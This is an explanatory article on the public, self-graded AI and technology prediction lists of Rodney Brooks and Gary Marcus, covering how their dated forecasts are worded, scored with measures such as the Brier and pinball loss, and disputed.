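# Annual self-scored prediction lists by AI skeptics: Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus and the disputes over their grades

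## What a self-scored prediction list is, and how predictions are graded

A self-scored prediction list is a dated set of predictions that its author publishes and later grades publicly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks began one on 1 January 2018, when he posted some forty predictions on his blog about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and space travel, with dates as late as 1 January 2050. After a reader commented that Chinese research money might upset his dates, Brooks promised to publish an update every year, starting on 1 January 2019, on which predictions he had got right and wrong. He has done so each January since. In the eighth update, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he noted that he was a quarter of the way through the thirty-two years his predictions cover.

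Brooks published his predictions because, he wrote, physicists, entrepreneurs and academics were making wild claims about AI and nobody bore any responsibility for being wrong. He put explicit dates on a public page so that readers could hold him to his own claims. In *Predictions Scorecard 2023 January 01* (2023) he described the yearly review as a way of "self certifying the seriousness of my predictions". The description is accurate, but it also points to the method's weakness, which is that Brooks grades his own predictions.

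Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, keeps a similar record on large language models (the systems trained to predict text that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the companies that sell them. He writes a new list for each year, while Brooks works through a single long list.

### The list-keepers and their interests

Brooks has spent fifty years in AI and robotics. He directed MIT's AI laboratory and its successor from 1997 to 2007, and he co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His doubts are mostly about speed. He argued in the 2018 post that people see a demonstration and badly underestimate how long the technology will take to spread. He also thinks some projects are misconceived. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* that Brooks calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoid robot assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

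Brooks has always had a stake in the technologies he makes predictions about. When he wrote the 2018 list, he was chairman and chief technology officer of Rethink Robotics and deputy chairman of the Toyota Research Institute's advisory board, according to his MIT CSAIL biography, *Rodney Brooks*. He has since co-founded Robust.AI, which makes Carter, a self-driving warehouse cart. In August 2026 the company named Marin Tchakarov chief executive and said it had deployed more than 100 robots, in *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026). Heater's *Rodney Brooks on the Realities of Deploying Robots* still described Brooks as chief technology officer just after the change.

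Brooks sells robots, and he gains if customers and investors prefer plain machines that do one job to humanoids that promise to do every job. His predictions support that preference, and he sometimes mentions his own business when grading them. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a grading post from July 2026, he described the staff who help the robotaxis (taxis with no human driver in the car) of Google's sister company Waymo, then remarked that his own company's robots need no remote operators and "just work". His company, Robust.AI, also carries his scorecard, Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, on its news page. These interests don't make his grades wrong, but they give readers reason to check the grades on humanoids and remote assistance more carefully than those on, say, flying cars.

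Marcus's doubts concern deep learning, a method that trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. Since about 2020, the leading laboratories have improved their models largely by scaling, which means using more data, more computing power and larger networks. In a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling improves a model's ability to predict words, which is different from comprehension, and that the "scaling laws" were observations that might stop holding. He later reviewed the essay claim by claim in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked the claims about scaling "still true".

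Marcus too has something at stake. The Robot Report lists an AI company that he co-founded and sold to Uber, five books, and an emeritus chair at New York University. He publishes his predictions in a newsletter that readers pay for, and he thanked 50,000 subscribers at the end of his list for 2025. Most of them came for skepticism, so he would be taking a risk if he told them that the skeptics had lost. He also has a rival programme to defend. He has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols, and his 2025 list predicts that it will become much more prominent. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* he counted the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a point in favour of neurosymbolic AI, because the model's training used a rule-based reward for checking some kinds of answer. That is a broad reading of "neurosymbolic", and it makes his prediction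 easier to grade as correct.

Brooks's and Marcus's records are not fully independent, so agreement between them adds little to what either one says alone. The Next Web (2019) reported at the launch of Robust.AI that both were among its five co-founders, with Marcus as chief executive and Brooks as chief technology officer. Marcus was still chief executive in October 2020, when AIwire (2020) quoted him as saying that the approach built heavily on deep learning "often fails in the real world". His list for 2025 cites Brooks twice, on humanoid robots and on driverless cars.

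Other critics of deep learning also revisit their old claims, but less strictly. The nearest case is Filip Piekniewski. His 2018 essay *The AI winter is well on its way*, also published by VentureBeat, argued that excitement over AI was faltering, above all in self-driving cars, and that an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, would follow. In *AI winter* (2018) he promised to review the claim periodically and add new evidence. That October he pointed to the coast-to-coast autonomous drive that Tesla had promised and then postponed. He also wrote yearly updates on California's test data for self-driving cars, including *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update* (2019), and in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality* (2021) he judged that his blog had predicted some recent events very well. But his restated claim gave no date for the winter, and he assessed his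 blog in general terms rather than grading each prediction. Brooks and Marcus are the two clear cases, though there may be others who are less widely read.

### Deciding whether a prediction came true

Resolution is the decision about whether a prediction came true, made once its date arrives. Resolution criteria are the conditions for that decision. A forecaster should ideally set them in advance, because once the outcome is known, everyone can tell which wording would favor whom.

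Brooks's predictions differ in how easily other people can grade them. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. A reader asked whether plug-in hybrids counted, since published forecasts of "electric" sales differed on whether to include them. Brooks answered that he meant truly electric cars, so anyone with the sales figures could then resolve the prediction. He also gave a window for the general availability of dexterous robot hands. Another reader pointed out that people would have to agree on a test before they could predict anything, and Brooks called him pedantic: "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" That leaves the grade to Brooks's own judgement some time in the 2030s.

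Criteria can also change between the prediction and the grade. In 2018, Brooks predicted that driverless taxi services would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant cars that manage without human help. In July 2026 he relaxed that condition to include services with remote assistance. This made his prediction more likely to fail, but he still marked it correct on the ground that no company could reach 50 cities in time. He graded it eighteen months before the deadline, which makes it an early call, a grade given in advance because the author regards the outcome as settled. A looser criterion can help or hurt the grader, and readers can only tell which by checking the original wording.

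A forecaster who publishes a self-scored list also chooses which predictions go on it. In the 2026 scorecard, Brooks recalled that he had nearly included a date by which Bitcoin, then trading at around 13,000 dollars, would fall to 200. He left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency. That was sensible, and it kept what would so far have been a bad miss off his record. Nobody can grade the predictions a forecaster considered but left out, so a published record always covers a selected set.

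### Measuring skill

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of resolved predictions that came true. Marcus reported in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct, a hit rate of 94 per cent. This figure means little unless the reader knows how hard the predictions were.

If a forecaster states probabilities, the Brier score gives a finer measure. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

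Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of predictions, p is the probability the forecaster gave each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who gives every event 50 per cent scores 0.25. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80 per cent of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 80 per cent should happen.

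Even these measures can miss what matters most, which is whether a forecaster foresees things that informed rivals do not. Suppose Ann and Ben each publish ten predictions, give each an 80 per cent probability, and see eight come true. Ann predicted that familiar things would continue, such as lawsuits already in court and known faults in a product, and informed rivals also gave her predictions 80 per cent. Ben predicted that products a whole industry had announced for the following year would not appear, and the same rivals gave his predictions only 30 per cent.

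| | Hit rate | Own Brier score | Rivals' Brier score on the same predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 80% | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Ann and Ben each have eight hits at (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and two misses at (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which add up to 1.6, or 0.16 per prediction. On Ann's list, the rivals scored the same as she did. On Ben's list, their eight errors added 0.49 each and their two successes 0.09 each, for an average of 0.41 per prediction. Ann and Ben have the same hit rate, the same Brier score and the same perfect calibration, but only Ben told his readers anything they could not have heard elsewhere. They differ in skill, which is measured against a baseline of what an informed rival or a simple rule would have predicted.

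Neither Brooks nor Marcus makes such a calculation easy. In 2018, a reader who worked on the forecasting platform Metaculus asked Brooks whether his dates stood for something like a 50 per cent chance. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" that the events he had marked "no earlier than" a given year would not come sooner. Taken literally, this makes the Brier score a count of errors, since every hit scores 0 and every miss scores 1, and a single miss would make him miscalibrated. He can hardly have meant it literally, because he told another reader in the same thread that he was sure to be wrong about many things. Marcus sorts his predictions for 2025 into high, medium and low confidence without attaching numbers, so readers can't tell how well calibrated he was. If "high" meant 95 per cent, sixteen hits out of seventeen is almost exactly what a calibrated forecaster would get. If it meant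 75 per cent, he should have expected about thirteen hits and was too cautious.

Readers can reconstruct a baseline for these predictions, but the comparison depends heavily on whose rival forecasts they choose. Brooks prefers to compare himself with the car industry. Hiltzik, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, recalls that through 2017 carmakers, developers and ride-hailing firms were predicting self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest, and Brooks reprints a slide of their promised dates in his reviews. His own dates look very good against those. But the companies had cars and shares to sell, and an informed outsider with nothing to sell would probably have named later years than the companies did. Marcus set his list for 2025 against Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of that year. His prediction that artificial general intelligence would not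 arrive in 2025 easily beats that guess, but it does no better than assuming that next year will look much like this one. The same assumption would also have led to his prediction that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue. Skeptics' predictions should always be compared with this assumption, because most of them are that something will not happen yet.

The baseline also has to date from the time of the prediction. In his third annual review, in January 2021, Brooks wrote that some of his predictions had come to look like "of course", though in 2018 readers had asked whether things would really take that long. Graders will give him too little credit if they forget what people believed in 2018, and too much if they remember only the loudest promises of that year.

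Brooks wrote in January 2026 that his predictions had held up pretty well and that, if anything, he had been a little too optimistic. Marcus graded himself correct on sixteen of seventeen. The remaining questions are how often the skeptics were right about things that informed people doubted at the time, and how far anyone can trust the grades they gave themselves.

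## January 2018: Brooks's list and its one-sided dates

*My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) has three tables of forecasts, with 43 rows in total. One covers self-driving, electric and flying cars, another covers robotics, AI and machine learning, and the last covers space travel, with the Hyperloop (a proposed passenger system in a near-vacuum tube) added at the end. His dates stop at 2050 because he would be 95 by then and probably too tired to dispute his scores. The forecasts range from things he thought were already happening, such as academics complaining about the limits of deep learning, to a robot with some real idea of its own existence, which he did not expect before 2050.

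Brooks called himself a "techno-realist" and denied being a pessimist. *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) describes the expectations he had wanted to slow down by publishing dates. Some people feared that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs, and others hoped that work on a safe haven on Mars was about to start. Because he was responding to people who expected things too early, 34 of the list's 43 rows give only a date before which he says something will not happen.

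### How Brooks judged the distance to deployment

Brooks sorted ideas by how much of the work engineers had already done. If nobody had shown an idea working in a laboratory, he put it a long, long way off, even if the physics allowed it. If it existed only as a prototype, he thought it was a long way off. If companies had deployed versions of it at scale and the remaining work was evolutionary, it might come fairly soon. Even then, people might not want it, so he allowed more time for adoption.

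By this test electric cars and reusable rockets were "easy". Makers of electric cars can use brakes, seats, windows and wipers developed over a century of car production. Reusable rockets also built on older technology, though they looked revolutionary. Germany had mass-produced liquid-fuelled V-2 rockets during the Second World War, engineers had been landing craft vertically on jet thrust since the 1950s, and missiles had used the kind of grid fins that steer SpaceX's returning Falcon boosters since the 1970s. The Hyperloop had no such history. Its developers would have to work out how to seal the capsules and supply them with air, how to run them through stations without stopping, and what to do with passengers stuck a hundred miles from the nearest exit. Brooks ruled out a regular service between two cities before 2050. When a reader pointed out that the prototypes had moved to a form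 of magnetic levitation, he took such a large design change as a sign that the technology was still undeveloped.

Brooks added two examples of delay, the first of which was the switch to a new system of internet addresses. The original system, IPv4, allows about four billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough. By 1996 they had defined a successor, IPv6. There was no technical obstacle to adopting it, yet at the end of 2017 it carried roughly 2 to 20 per cent of network traffic, depending on the category. Brooks's rules of thumb were based on how fast people replace equipment, how mature the solution is and how much anyone needs it. He admitted that they would have led him to expect IPv6 everywhere by about 2010.

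IPv6 is still not used everywhere. Half of Google's users connected over it for the first time on 28 March 2026, and the share stayed there only briefly, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* (2026). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that this figure covers only Google's users. APNIC, the registry for internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, puts worldwide use at 43 per cent by its own count.

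The other example was SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket. The company announced it in April 2011 and expected to fly it in 2013. It first moved the rocket to a launch pad on 28 December 2017, four days before Brooks published his list. By then it expected to fly the rocket in 2018, seven years after the announcement instead of two.

The method is better at ranking ideas than at dating them. Brooks did not say how many years usually separate a laboratory demonstration from a product, so a reader can't tell why he chose 2048 rather than, say, 2040 for a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog. He acknowledged that some of his numbers were rough. He wrote that researchers had covered less than 1 per cent of the distance to human-level intelligence, then said that he had made up the percentage.

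More than eight years later, Brooks gave some estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and hardware needs longer. A technology that reshapes the whole economy takes more than fifty years of deployment at scale to do so. These figures came too late to justify the 2018 dates, but they can help readers interpret them. If an idea had no solid demonstration in 2018, ten years is about the least time it could need, and far less than Brooks would now call typical.

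Some commenters on the 2018 post doubted the method itself. One noted that the first analogue mobile phones and the iPhone X were also about 32 years apart, and asked whether another change of that size might happen in the period the predictions covered. Brooks answered that mobile phones could develop alongside the old telephone system, whereas driverless cars need street space that other people already use, so every city would have its own fight about it. The reader replied that Paris had built hundreds of kilometres of cycle lanes within ten years, angering many motorists. Brooks agreed that change was possible, but wondered whether the rest of the world could be as progressive as Paris.

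Others argued that China's spending on AI researchers would bring all the dates forward. Brooks replied by citing *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on software projects which argues that adding people to a late project makes it later. He added that large numbers of researchers help only once somebody has formulated the problem well. A reader objected that the book is about projects already under way, while China was starting many new ones, any of which might produce the right formulation. Brooks answered, "We'll see what happens!"

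### The rules he set for himself

Brooks expected arguments about his predictions, so he tried to word them precisely. Shortly before he wrote the post, he had tweeted that the next people to land on the Moon would have the help of many AI and machine learning systems, and that the last people to land there had none. In a widely shared reply, someone argued that Apollo had used machine learning, because its engineers tracked the spacecraft with Kalman filtering, which uses Bayesian updating to estimate a position from noisy measurements. Brooks accepted this description of Apollo's methods but disagreed that they were machine learning. He wrote that a machine learning system builds a representation from examples and saves it for use on later problems, and that a Kalman filter saves no such representation.

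Brooks concluded that people will try very hard to hold on to their ideas about technology. He expected that he would have to argue with many of them, and that they would claim that things he had predicted against had already happened.

Brooks had a point about flying cars. He noted in July 2026 that the term had come to mean electric helicopters that have no wheels and cannot move on the ground. But his forecast also gives him a ready answer to anyone who says a predicted event has happened, whether they have a genuine counterexample or are stretching a definition. Readers can tell which only if Brooks defined the event beforehand, and some of his definitions are more precise than others. His definition of a flying car is quite specific. The vehicle must be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can. It must also take a person in office clothes, with no pilot's licence and at most a few hours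 of special training, on a journey of about 100 miles, much of it in the air, without prior arrangement. For an AI system with an ongoing existence "at the level of a mouse", he wrote only that he would need a whole new blog post to explain it.

Above the table, Brooks also wrote that his driverless-car milestones "are not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses", and that the true test would come when operators were making money. Most rows omit this condition. Only the row about garages where cars park themselves uses the word "profitable", while the first taxi row specifies pick-up points, weather and time of day. A grader who follows the text above the table needs to see a company's accounts, but one who follows the taxi row only needs to check how the service operates. The stricter reading also favours Brooks, because a taxi service that opened early and lost money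 would not count against him.

Brooks said in January 2020 that he would not edit the original post, even to correct typos, and that he would copy its tables into each review. The copies are not always exact. The July 2026 review gives 2021 as the date for the first driverless taxi service, but the 2018 post gives 2022.

### What each kind of date means

Brooks used three labels: NET ("no earlier than"), BY, and NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050). He sometimes put a NET and a BY on the same prediction to make a window. He did not say in 2018 whether "BY 2018" included 2018 itself, but his 2020 review made clear that it did.

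| Format | Rows | Meaning | Wrong if | Right if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET 2028 | 28 | It will not happen before 2028 | It happens before 2028 | 2028 begins and it has not happened |
| BY 2018 | 4 | It will have happened by the end of 2018 | 2018 ends and it has not happened | It happens by the end of 2018 |
| NET 2023 BY 2027 | 5 | It will happen from 2023 to 2027 | It happens before 2023, or 2027 ends without it | It happens from 2023 to 2027 |
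| NIML | 6 | It will not happen before 2050 | It happens before 2050 | 2050 begins and it has not happened |

A few of the 28 NET rows have separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product. A row on conversational agents has a second date, 2025, with no label.

A NET prediction can fail only if the event comes early. Once the year arrives without it, the prediction is permanently correct, even if the event never happens. Brooks's Mars predictions show how generous this is. He gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using cargo that had landed before them, and NET 2036 for a permanent colony. In July 2026 he wrote that he had been taken in by the hype and now thought both dates "wildly optimistic", but he still expected to mark them "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

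His own examples of delay show the same gap. If he had followed his rules of thumb in 1996 and written "IPv6 in universal use, NET 2010", he would have been at least sixteen years too early, but his grading method would have counted the prediction as correct. His main argument in the post was that new technology always takes longer than people think, himself included, yet the format he chose doesn't penalize dates that are too early. He acknowledged the problem in his 2020 review, saying he might start marking NET predictions that had proved correct but whose events still hadn't happened years later.

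BY predictions have the opposite bias, since a forecaster can name a distant year and still be right if the event comes much sooner. Brooks made little use of this. Three of his four BY-only rows concern academics and journalists writing about the limits of deep learning, and the fourth predicted that a private company would take people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018. One of the three, dated BY 2017, was hardly a prediction, since he published it on 1 January 2018 and commented that it was already happening. He knew that BY was the riskier format, and told a reader that he felt comfortable with all his predictions and worried only that he had "used too many BY's".

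A NIML prediction is a NET prediction with the year 2050. It can be refuted at any time before then but not confirmed, so a NIML row should stay out of the hit rate for 32 years unless it fails. Brooks did not wait that long for the Hyperloop row, which he marked correct when the last of the Hyperloop companies went out of business. His early call is sensible, but it relies on the judgement that nobody will try again in the next quarter of a century.

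Brooks can be wrong in both directions only when he gives a window, with both a NET and a BY date, and he gave five. For suborbital tourist flights more often than once a week, he gave NET 2022 BY 2026. No company reached that rate before 2022, so he was right about the NET half. He conceded the BY half in July 2026, because one of the two companies in the business had paused its flights to work on a Moon lander and the other was still building a new vehicle. A grader who scores each date separately would record one hit and one miss for such a row, while a grader who scores the row as a whole would record a miss.

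### The case for "no earlier than"

One-sided dates are easy to check, and they suited a reply to people who had made BY predictions of their own. SpaceX planned to send two paying customers around the Moon in late 2018 and to land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks answered with NET 2020 for the Moon trip and NET 2026 for the Mars landing. If SpaceX had kept to its schedule, readers could have confirmed that he was wrong as soon as it happened, from a single news report, without probabilities or a panel of judges.

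The executives could also revise their promises much more easily than Brooks could revise his dates. The chairman of Daimler said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. Brooks recorded that in November 2019 a later head of the company announced a "reality check" on self-driving cars. He added arrows to his slide of the car industry's promises as the dates slipped. His criticism of these changes was credible because he had fixed his own dates.

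NET dates also fit what an engineer is likely to know. Brooks could list what somebody would have to invent, test and manufacture before flying cars went on sale, and estimate the least time that would take. He had no comparable way to estimate the most time, as a BY date would require, because that depends on investors, regulators and whether anyone wants the product. Next to his NET 2036 for flying cars, he noted "a real possibility" that they would not arrive by 2050.

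Readers easily mistake a NET date for a best guess. One reader saw NET 2028 for a robot that delivers parcels inside the front door, and worked out that his six-year-old daughter would be about 16 when robots could do all the work. Another called the first crewed mission to Mars "by 2032" completely unrealistic, although Brooks had said only that it would not happen before 2032. Some of Brooks's own remarks encourage the confusion. He wrote beside NET 2036 for the Mars colony that it would be magical if this happened "by then", which makes 2036 sound like a hopeful target.

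### Why linked predictions are not separate hits

Many of the rows describe successive stages of one development. Brooks gave NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service in a major American city, NET 2025 for services in ten major cities, and NET 2028 for services in 50 of the 100 biggest. Each stage requires the one before it, so if the first service had opened in 2029, all three predictions would have been right. Even when the date of one stage doesn't settle the others, the stages share causes. Expensive sensors, for instance, would delay all three.

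Suppose each of the three predictions has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If they were independent, Brooks would get all three right 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If they always succeeded or failed together, he would get all three right 90 per cent of the time. He can expect an average of 2.7 hits in both cases, but when the predictions succeed or fail together, three hits are no more evidence of his skill than one.

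The same is true elsewhere in the tables. Flying cars go on sale, then make up 0.01 per cent of American cars, then 0.1 per cent. Electric cars reach 30 per cent of sales, then nearly all sales. On Mars, cargo comes first, then people, then a colony. A home robot is first shown in the laboratory, then sold as an expensive product, then as an affordable one.

These sequences are a strength of the forecasts. A reader named Kevin told Brooks that the order of inventions was more informative than the dates, because most new technologies depend on earlier ones that partly worked. Brooks replied that he had partly used the order to set the dates. The 43 rows are therefore not 43 separate tests.

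### Putting a price on being early or late

A scoring rule can penalize lateness by measuring how far off a date was, but it needs a probability, which Brooks did not give. The calculations that follow assume that an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening before its NET year. Brooks did not make that assumption, and it is less certain than his own statement that he was "100% sure".

Under this assumption, NET 2036 means that there is a 10 per cent chance of the event before 2036 and a 90 per cent chance of it later. Statisticians would call 2036 the 10 per cent quantile of the event's date. A prediction with a limit on one side only is a quantile, as *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) explains, and the usual score for it is the quantile score, also known as the pinball loss. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval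 forecasts*, write it as follows:

Loss = (1{y ≤ x} − α) × (x − y)

Here x is the date in the prediction, y is the date of the event, and α is the quantile, in this case 0.1. The term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the event came no later than the stated date and 0 otherwise. Lower losses are better. Each year by which the event comes before the stated date adds 0.9 to the loss, and each year by which it comes after adds 0.1.

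Take Brooks's NET 2036 for flying cars, and compare him with an imaginary rival who played safe in 2018 and said NET 2020.

| Flying cars go on sale in | Brooks (NET 2036) | Rival (NET 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 |
| 2046 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 |

If a grader marks the predictions only right or wrong, the rival is right in both cases and Brooks only in the second. The rival therefore never does worse than Brooks, even though the rival gave readers almost no information. Under the pinball loss, Brooks gets a large penalty if flying cars come in 2028, but he scores better than the rival if they come in 2046, because he named a later and more informative date.

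The scoring rule penalizes early arrivals nine times as heavily as late ones so that a forecaster gets the lowest loss on average by naming the date before which he believes the event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Let p be the chance that the event comes before the stated date. If he moves the date slightly later, his loss grows at a rate of 0.9 per year if the event comes before it, and shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per year if the event comes after it. These effects balance when 0.9 × p = 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.1.

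If we read Brooks's dates literally, as leaving no chance of an early arrival, α is 0. A forecast then loses a full point for each year the event arrives early and nothing if it arrives late, as in his own grading. Under that rule, a forecaster can avoid ever losing a point by writing NET 2018 beside everything, but those forecasts would be the least useful.

Under the 10 per cent assumption, about three of 28 well-calibrated NET predictions should come true too early. If none did, the most likely explanation would be that Brooks had chosen safe dates, though he might also have been lucky. The chance of no early arrivals would be about 5 per cent if the predictions were independent (0.9 to the power of 28), and higher for predictions as closely linked as his.

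A practical drawback of the score is that graders can't calculate the final loss until the event happens, and can give only a minimum before then. The loss for the imaginary IPv6 prediction, NET 2010, would have been at least 1.6 by 2026, and that minimum would still be growing by 0.1 a year.

For windows, Allen and colleagues describe the interval score, which starts with the width of the window and adds a penalty if the event falls outside it. Brooks expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, NET 2023 BY 2027. Assume that he gave it an 80 per cent chance of falling inside the window and 10 per cent on either side. The penalty is 2/α for each year outside, and α is now 0.2, the total chance of a miss, so each year costs 10 points:

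Score = (2027 − 2023) + 10 × (years outside the window)

The penalty would be 4 for an event in 2025, 4 + 20 = 24 for one in 2021, and 4 + 30 = 34 for one in 2030. (This treats the years as plain numbers. Counting all of 2027 as part of the window would make it a year wider.) The penalty includes the window's width because otherwise a forecaster could write "NET 2019 BY 2049" and be right about nearly everything. Even if the event fell inside it, that window would get a penalty of 30, compared with 10 for Brooks's window for dexterous robot hands, NET 2030 BY 2040.

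The interval score also shows how much risk a BY date adds. It equals ten times the sum of two pinball losses, one for each end of the window. If the "next big thing" arrived in 2030, the NET 2023 end would account for 7 of the 34 points and the BY 2027 end for the other 27. Had Brooks written only NET 2023, he would have scored just those 7 points, and he would have been right by the rules of his own tables. A grader comparing him with someone who gave no BY date should not count the extra 27 against him, because the other forecaster avoided predicting a latest date.

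Brooks could have spared his readers these assumptions by stating how sure he was of each date. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asks people to do this in an online forecasting exercise of about 30 questions on the future of AI. They give a probability for half of the questions and a range they are 90 per cent sure of for the rest, so that those who turn out to be wrong can see whether they were confident or only guessing. Brooks's tables don't separate confident predictions from guesses. He gave a plain NET date both for electric car sales and for venture capitalists realising that a start-up needs more than deep learning (NET 2021), although he added to the second that there would be "no way to know when things change exactly".

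## The first grades: Brooks's colour code and his predictions about deep learning

Brooks began grading his list on 1 January 2019 with *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019). He copied the three tables from the 2018 post, added a fourth column to each for updates, and kept this layout in later reviews. Every update starts with its date, so readers can see what he thought in a given year and whether he later changed his mind.

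He also coloured the dates in the tables once he could tell whether he had been right. Green means he was right. Red means he was too pessimistic, because the event came sooner than he had said it could. Blue means he was too optimistic, because the event had not come by the year he gave. Lighter blue marks NET predictions that held but whose events still had not happened years later. In January 2025 he added a "hemming and hawing" label, mostly for technology that seems to have arrived but relies on people working out of sight.

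Brooks wrote that green meant he had got things "exactly right", but a count of green dates includes both BY predictions that came true on time and NET ("no earlier than") predictions whose events merely hadn't happened yet.

### The yearly counts

In January 2019 Brooks counted five green predictions and no red or blue ones. Judging by his comments, two were about doubts over deep learning and three were about space. Virgin Galactic had taken people on a suborbital flight in December 2018, no American rocket had launched people into orbit that year, and SpaceX had dropped its plan to send customers round the Moon on a Falcon Heavy. Brooks graded the last prediction early, since he had dated the event no earlier than 2020.

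The stated count stayed at five for the next three years, but by 2021 it was out of date. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), the paragraph explaining the colours still gives five green dates and no red, although Brooks recorded new successes and admitted an error elsewhere in the post. He repeated the figure in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), saying there were no new ones "in January 2020", so he had evidently copied an old paragraph. In January 2023 he counted 14 green dates, one red and the first deep blue. Four of the green dates were new, so ten had already been green a year earlier. The blue one was apparently his prediction that a second company would carry people into orbit on an American rocket by 2022, because Boeing had still not done so.

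In the 2022 review, the date for the first driverless taxi service also changed from NET 2022 to NET 2021. This did not affect the grade, because Brooks waited until January 2022 to call the prediction correct, as the original date required. In January 2026, however, he wrote that he had not changed any of the text in the first three columns since 2018.

Brooks first used the lighter blue in January 2022, for his prediction that freeway lanes reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. The prediction had held, but he had expected somebody to try to build such lanes, and nobody was trying. He asked whether he deserved credit for predicting that something would not happen "for a while" when no one was working on it. He had the same doubt about garages where cars park themselves, yet a year later he called that prediction correct too. The colour code doesn't set how many years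 must pass before a green date turns light blue, so Brooks decides case by case.

In January 2021 Brooks also refused to accept Covid as an excuse for other forecasters' missed deadlines. He argued that people who set optimistic dates always underestimate what might go wrong, and that the pandemic was just one more thing they had not expected.

### Press, academics and investors

Eight of the 14 rows in the 2018 table on robotics and AI are about software, or about what people think of AI.

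| Prediction | Date | Brooks's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Academics voice doubts about deep learning | BY 2017 | Right (January 2019) |
| The technical press reports the limits of deep learning and of game-playing systems | BY 2018 | Right (January 2019) |
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Right (January 2021) |
| Investors realise that a start-up needs more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Too pessimistic (January 2021) |
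| The press and researchers move beyond the Turing test and Asimov's laws | NET 2022 | Right (January 2024) |
| A "next big thing" in AI emerges beyond deep learning | NET 2023 BY 2027 | Right (January 2024) |
| A conversational agent carries long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Half met (January 2024), too optimistic (January 2026) |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Not yet due |

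Brooks had good evidence for the prediction in the first row, but he published it after the prediction's deadline. In January 2019 he cited researchers at Auburn University, who had shown that a well-trained network could misidentify ordinary objects at unusual angles, such as a school bus on its side across a snowy road. A Toronto group had pasted objects, including an elephant, into photographs of real scenes. The network often failed to recognise the pasted object, which could also change how the network labelled other things in the picture. Brooks also listed newspaper and magazine pieces by academics. One was by Ernest Davis of New York University and his colleague Marcus, who became Brooks's business partner in 2019.

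His evidence for the prediction about the technical press is weaker, and a strict grader would give him half the point. He pointed to articles about weak language understanding, overhyped deep learning and an Amazon recruiting tool that had learned a bias against women. As he describes them, none deals with the second half of the prediction, the limits of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) in game play. A year later he cited criticism of game-playing systems, but it dated from 2019 and came mostly from blog posts.

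Brooks's prediction about the popular press is even harder to score in his favour. In January 2020 he judged that reporters were "not quite at the tipping point" of declaring the era of deep learning over. A year later he decided that they had reached it. His main evidence was an article in *The Economist* reporting that people were beginning to understand AI's limitations and that many felt it had failed to deliver. The article was about overselling, as Brooks himself said, and didn't claim that an era had ended. He also conceded in the same comment that hype was still the main theme of AI coverage. He marked the prediction as correct, but it looks like a miss by its 2018 wording.

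The only date Brooks marked red in his first five reviews was the one for his prediction about investors. In January 2021 he said that he had written it while frustrated with venture capitalists, that this had been "stupid of me", and that many of them had seen through the hype and were concentrating on fundamentals. He deserves credit for volunteering an error nobody could have proved, since he had warned in 2018 that there would be no way to date the change. But he may have been too hard on himself. In January 2022 he complained of "massive funding" for two new companies, Wayve and Waabi, that were trying to solve self-driving almost entirely through learning. If investors were still backing that approach in 2021, his NET 2021 had arguably held, which makes the red grade as uncertain as some of the green ones.

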